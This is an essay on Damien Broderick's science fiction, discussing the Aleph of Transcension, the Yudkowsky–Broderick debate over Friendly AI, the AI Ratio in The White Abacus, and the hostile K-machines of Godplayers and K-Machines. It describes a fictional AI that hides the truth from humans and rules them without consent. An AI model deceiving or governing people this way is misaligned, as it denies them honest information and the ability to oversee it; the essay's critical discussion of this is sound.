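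Anyone who wants to defend the Aleph further needs a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on understanding its motives. The dog can trust its owner because of years of food and walks. People might similarly accept a ruler they don't understand if its record is good, but Amanda's people can't judge the Aleph's record, because it decides what they know about the world and seems to hide even the progress of AI from them.

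The opacity of the Aleph's motives also answers Yudkowsky better than it answers Dai. Cruelty depends largely on motive, so it is harder to judge when the motive is hidden. Dai's complaint was that people did not know the truth and could not leave, which is true whatever the Aleph's reasons are. A reason beyond human understanding might justify this, but any ruler, including a bad one, could claim to have such a reason.

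Yudkowsky agreed in *Creating Friendly AI* that minds smarter than ours are "fundamentally incomprehensible". He did not think this excused their behaviour, because he defined Friendliness by the actions and outcomes "that a human would view as benevolent". An AI could reason in ways nobody could follow, and even correct its programmers' ethics, but he expected people to recognise its conduct as good. He and Broderick could therefore agree that humans would understand little about such minds but disagree about whether the Aleph had behaved acceptably.

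### A mind that began as a man

The defence that the Aleph's motives are opaque to humans would fit better if the Aleph had been a machine from the start. If it kept some of Abdel-Malik's attachments and resentments, people should be able to recognise some of its motives, and "humanishly cruel" may be accurate. If it outgrew them all, its motives may be opaque, but its human origin gives no reason to expect it to care about humans. The repeated reunion may be a sign that it kept some of these feelings.

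Yudkowsky had reason to worry about a ruler who had once been human. *Creating Friendly AI* argues that evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse power, and that other kinds of mind need not share it. He was willing to let a Friendly AI acquire enormous power only if this tendency was limited to humans, and an AI grown from a human mind might still have it.

He did not object to uploads as such, and said in the June post that a designed AI should be at least as good as any upload. But he wanted the AI's morality not to depend on who had built it, and wrote that programmers who gave their own moral patterns a privileged place would be "stealing" something that belonged to humanity. He was not discussing the novel there, but the objection seems to apply to the Aleph, which grew from one man's mind and ended up governing everyone. The charge of stealing hardly fits Abdel-Malik himself, who was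 dead and frozen at the time.

### The novelist's freedom and the engineer's

Some of Broderick's irritation was about authorship. Yudkowsky had twice announced that the Aleph was not his work, as if a fictional AI ought to follow his design unless someone explained why it didn't. Broderick was right to reject that. A novelist can put any sort of mind in charge of the world, and *Transcension* would lose one of its main surprises if the Aleph were honest with everyone. Yudkowsky seems to have accepted this in practice, since he complained about the Aleph but recommended the book in the same review.

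A character in a novel has no more duty to follow volitional Friendliness than to follow the rules of boxing, but somebody has to decide what a real AI should aim at. If engineers found that their machine was following rules they could not understand, they would have a good reason not to put it in charge of anything. Broderick's reply did not claim that a real superintelligence should behave like the Aleph, or that people should put up with one that did.

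In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky later described the sort of superintelligence he would prefer. It would improve the way the world works and then withdraw from view, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and it would vanish once nobody needed it. The Aleph also stays so far in the background that Amanda's people do not know what it is hiding from them. At the end it takes the solar system apart and then vanishes too.

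## Machine minds as friends and enemies in the other novels

The Aleph has no equal on Earth, so nobody in *Transcension* can be its friend in the ordinary sense or fight it with any hope of winning. Broderick's other novels include both machine friends and enemies. *The White Abacus*, published in the United States in 1997, retells *Hamlet* with an AI as the prince's loyal companion. In *Godplayers* (2005) and its sequel *K-Machines* (2006), a family of altered humans is at war with machines.

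### A robot Horatio

In Shakespeare's play, Hamlet must avenge his father, whom his uncle has murdered, and the level-headed Horatio survives to tell the story. Broderick moves the court to the asteroid Psyche and renames Hamlet Telmah, which is his name spelled backwards. Telmah's enemy is the assassin Feng, who shares his name with the uncle in the old Danish legend behind the play. Horatio becomes an AI called Ratio. Broderick told the broadcaster Ramona Koval in a 1999 ABC radio interview about the book that he had shortened the name so that it "contains the idea of reason". Koval republished the interview after his death in *Vale Damien Broderick, Australian SF writer, thinker and futurist*.

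Humans and AIs share most of this future. The novel calls them "hu" and "ai", which Hachette's *The White Abacus* explains as augmented humans and artificial minds. They cross the galaxy through teleportation gates called hex gates. Nearly all of them are connected to the Gestell, which Broderick described to Koval as a vast collective AI system. He supposed that the humans connect through chips in their brains, but said the book never makes this clear. They "aks" the Gestell for information, a verb that looks like a misprint for "ask" and means "access". Gestell is also the philosopher Martin Heidegger's word for the technological outlook that treats everything as a resource, so Broderick may have meant the name as a joke or a warning.

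Broderick called this society "a kind of anarchistic collective of humans and ai", but it does have an authority that gives orders. In the extract that Koval printed with the interview, the ai Conclave assigns Ratio to a human committee on the day Ratio is born. Most new AIs spend that day rushing around the galaxy, but Ratio gets only four hours in the solar system, for reasons it "barely understood at that time". It doesn't resent this. The phrase "at that time" implies that Ratio understood later, so the Conclave probably just hadn't explained its reasons.

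Psyche's people allow no AIs on the asteroid, and their religion forbids the hex gates because anyone who used one would lose the chance of rebirth. The Kirkus review of *The White Abacus* describes them as barbaric but rich in energy, which they draw from an object resembling a white hole. A struggle for power on Psyche could therefore affect everyone else.

That is why the Conclave tells Ratio to befriend Telmah when he visits Earth. Agapow (1998), in a newsgroup review titled *"The White Abacus" by Damien Broderick*, writes that Ratio must disconnect from the Gestell, which is unthinkable to an AI, then infiltrate the asteroid society and stop a warlord who threatens all sentient beings. In *Hamlet*, the king sends the prince's friends Rosencrantz and Guildenstern to watch him, so Ratio has Horatio's name but begins with their job. The friendship still seems to become genuine. Ratio gives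 up a good deal for it, and Agapow found the character a melancholy exile from its own kind.

Cutting Ratio off from the Gestell also makes the novel easier to write, because a single AI among humans can tell a story in ordinary sentences, while a mind that was part of a huge collective intelligence might be impossible to use as a narrator. Ratio gives up its link to a greater mind to live among people, whereas Mathewmark becomes partly a machine before he approaches the Aleph.

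Broderick thought a story like this arguably needs "a small group who live something like the way we live now", so that the author can bring them into contact with the stranger world outside. He did the same five years later with the enclaves of *Transcension*.

### What Ratio finds strange about humans

Broderick told Koval that Ratio continually observes "these strange passionate uncontrollable driven creatures who are humans". Telmah, one of the humans it observes, spends much of the book in torment.

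But Ratio has strong feelings of its own. It remembers being "dizzy with love" on its first day, when the older AIs welcomed it as family. It is probably puzzled by what passion makes humans do, rather than by passion itself. Agapow mentions two AIs exchanging notes on whether humans are preprogrammed to act against their own interests. Telmah is a good test case, because an avenger in a *Hamlet* story can expect to die as a result.

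The question also applies to the novel as a retelling, because Telmah's actions mostly follow Shakespeare's plot. According to AustLit's summary, a critical essay finds that Broderick kept the essentials of that plot, changed the ending, and structured the novel with terms from Harold Bloom, a critic best known for studying how writers struggle against their predecessors. In Hachette's outline, the Ophelia figure, a formidable woman called the Warrior Rose, "shockingly revises the fate of her lover". If so, a human breaks the pattern that the AIs were wondering about. Agapow thought the theme deserved more room. It takes over the last hundred pages, just as the revenge plot reaches its bloody climax, and he felt that it weakened the climax without being fully developed itself.

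Broderick also invented genderless pronouns for this future, and Ratio's is "se". In the interview he called Ratio "he", corrected himself, and said he didn't know whether to pronounce "se" as "say" or "see". Kirkus Reviews found the pronouns "ho-hum", but they avoid both assigning a sex to a machine and calling a friend "it".

Broderick said that finding humans strange is in some ways always the science fiction writer's stance too. Ratio is therefore partly a device for looking at people from outside, and none of this is necessarily a forecast of how AIs will think.

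### The Contest of Worlds

Broderick wrote *Godplayers* and *K-Machines* with a grant from the Australia Council, the Australian government's arts funding body. The grant, awarded in November 2003, funded him for 2004 and 2005 to write fiction about the singularity. Reactor's *Damien Broderick*, an author page at a science fiction magazine, calls the books "a diptych based on the Singularity" and dates the fellowship to 2005–6. The earlier dates fit better because *Godplayers* was on sale by May 2005.

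A reader might not guess the subject from the opening. August Seebeck is a medical student who also works with sheep and cattle in the Australian outback. He is an orphan, and the year in his world has eleven months, with no August. His great-aunt Tansy tells him that corpses appear in her upstairs bath on Saturday nights and vanish by morning. He waits in the bathroom, and two young women drag a body in through the window. One is Maybelline, a sister he never knew he had. The other is Lune, an expert in "computational ontology", and he falls in love with her at once.

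According to Kirkus Reviews (2005), August eventually learns that he belongs to a large family of Players in the Contest of Worlds, who can move between alternate universes. Marks on his foot are implants that open the gateways. The Players and the K-machines are fighting to exterminate each other. August soon acquires a sun-powered weapon in the palm of his hand and the ability to raise the dead. According to the publisher's blurb reproduced by AustLit, he also brings himself back to life.

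### A universe that runs on computation

Hachette's page for *Yggdrasil Station*, the later one-volume edition of these books, describes their cosmos as "a meta-reality built from ontological computation". Ontology is the study of what exists, so the phrase presumably means that a computation produces everything that exists.

In a computer game, a door is some numbers in memory, with rules for what happens when a character pushes it. Characters must obey those rules, but a programmer can change the numbers so that the door opens into a different building. If the physical world works this way, someone with a programmer's access could join two universes with a doorway, or restore a dead man by writing back the pattern he had while he was alive. The reviews don't describe the mechanism behind August's powers, but the premise would account for both his gateways and his resurrections.

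In the novels, as Broderick told Locus, AIs find a way to edit the rules of the computed universe they live in. This is an extra assumption, since the inhabitants of a computed universe might be unable to change its rules, just as a character in a game usually cannot change the game's code. Editing the rules goes well beyond what the Aleph does to the solar system, because rearranging planets leaves the laws of physics alone. It also sounds dangerous for the AIs, because they would be editing the computation they run on.

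A computed universe also doesn't need a designer. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *K-Machines*, the second book raises the question of whether anything is real or whether everything belongs to "a super video game". A game normally has a maker and a purpose, but the world could simply be made of computation, without a maker, a purpose or any players.

### The K-machines

It isn't entirely clear what the K-machines are. The corpse in Tansy's bath is a "deformer", part flesh and part machine, and Kirkus Reviews describes it as the K-machines' avatar. This suggests the K-machines are somewhere else and send bodies to fight for them. Publishers Weekly calls the enemy "implacable cyborgs". The reviews and publishers' outlines don't explain where the K-machines came from or what the K means.

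They also leave out why the war began. Hachette writes that the K-machines "detest and slaughter humans" but doesn't say why. August can't find out either, because none of his supposed siblings will tell him why the K-machines are their enemies or what the rules of the conflict are.

The publisher's blurb quoted in AustLit's entry for *K-Machines* calls the machines "dread, passionate". Murderous machines in fiction are more often cold. They kill people for being in their way, and would probably leave them alone if they moved. An enemy that hates people has a reason to chase them from one universe to the next, as the K-machines do. Hatred might also come from a grievance, which people can sometimes settle, but the reviews don't mention anyone trying to.

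One of the epigraphs to *K-Machines* is Emily Dickinson's "I like a look of Agony, Because I know it's true". Dickinson goes on to say that people do not fake convulsions. If Broderick chose the epigraph with the machines in mind, he may have wanted readers to take their passions as real. The AI in *The White Abacus* finds humans strange for being so passionate, whereas passion is one of the few things readers learn about the machines in *K-Machines*.

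### Who holds the superhuman power?

The K-machines are a people at war, so they pose a different kind of threat from the Aleph, a single AI that rules everyone. People under the Aleph have to live with what it permits, while the Players have to avoid being killed but can fight back and might win. The blurb for *K-Machines* calls the war the Players' "ancient task", and a war usually lasts only while neither side is strong enough to finish it. The K-machines are therefore probably not far more capable than their opponents, and the reviews don't establish that they are superintelligent.

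The Players have a better claim to superhuman power. Publishers Weekly's review of *Godplayers* calls them godlike, and Hachette asks whether the Seebecks are even human. But the blurb for the first book gives August an average intellect. He can raise the dead but is no cleverer than he was as a student, so he is far from superintelligent.

August also meets what the AustLit blurb calls "the Good Machine that killed everyone on one world", which appears to be separate from the K-machines. A machine that can kill a world's population is closer in power to the Aleph than the half-flesh agent in the bathtub is. The blurb doesn't explain the name, which could be ironic or could reflect the machine's belief that it was doing good.

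Whoever set up the Contest may stand above all of these. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the siblings squabble over worlds left to them by a father who is "not necessarily absent". The entry refers readers to "Godgame", its heading for stories in which someone powerful runs a game with other people as the pieces. The father is the obvious candidate, though the entry doesn't say that he made the rules. It also notes that the hero of such a book may in some sense have written the story he is living in, which would make August himself a candidate. Worlds Without End's *K-Machines* adds that "survival of the gods themselves" depends on a human victory, though these gods may be the Players or something above them.

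In a remark to Locus, Broderick attributes the deepest power, rewriting reality, to AIs. The K-machines are the natural candidates, but they send assassins after a medical student, which they would have little need to do if they could edit the universe freely. More likely, they have only limited access to the computation, or some other mind did the rewriting.

### Amber, the ending and the one-volume edition

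The family plot comes from Roger Zelazny's Amber novels, in which quarrelsome royal siblings travel between parallel worlds and scheme over their missing father's throne. Zelazny's hero begins without his memory and must work out who his relatives are, and August is nearly as ignorant. Broderick acknowledged the debt. Kirkus Reviews found the resemblance uncomfortable, while Publishers Weekly took it as homage. Zelazny's royal family gets its power from a magical pattern that underlies reality, and computation plays a similar role in Broderick's novels.

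Kirkus Reviews also complained that *Godplayers* was "in places frankly unintelligible" and wanted less cleverness and more plot. Publishers Weekly agreed that the purpose of the game stays unclear and that the sequel adds to the confusion, but it enjoyed both books and thought *Godplayers* made the loss of certainty fun. Some of the confusion is clearly deliberate, since August doesn't understand the Contest either. Despite these complaints, *Godplayers* was a finalist for the 2006 Locus Award for best science fiction novel, and *K-Machines* won the 2006 Aurealis Award.

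The outcome of the war is hard to establish. Hachette promises a final transformation at Yggdrasil Station, "at the death and dawn of spacetime", where the heroes die and live again, but does not reveal who wins. The Publishers Weekly reviewer finished *K-Machines* expecting another volume. In Norse myth, Yggdrasil is the tree that holds the worlds together, and dead warriors fight all day in Odin's hall and rise again to eat in the evening, so the name may be a reference to a contest that starts over.

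In 2020 Broderick published revised versions of *Godplayers* and *K-Machines* as a single ebook, *Yggdrasil Station*. In its introduction, quoted in Author Wars' *Yggdrasil Station*, he called *K-Machines* "the rest of the story" and said he had always hoped to see the whole arc in one volume. Splitting the story can't have helped readers, since Publishers Weekly had reviewed *Godplayers* as a stand-alone novel.
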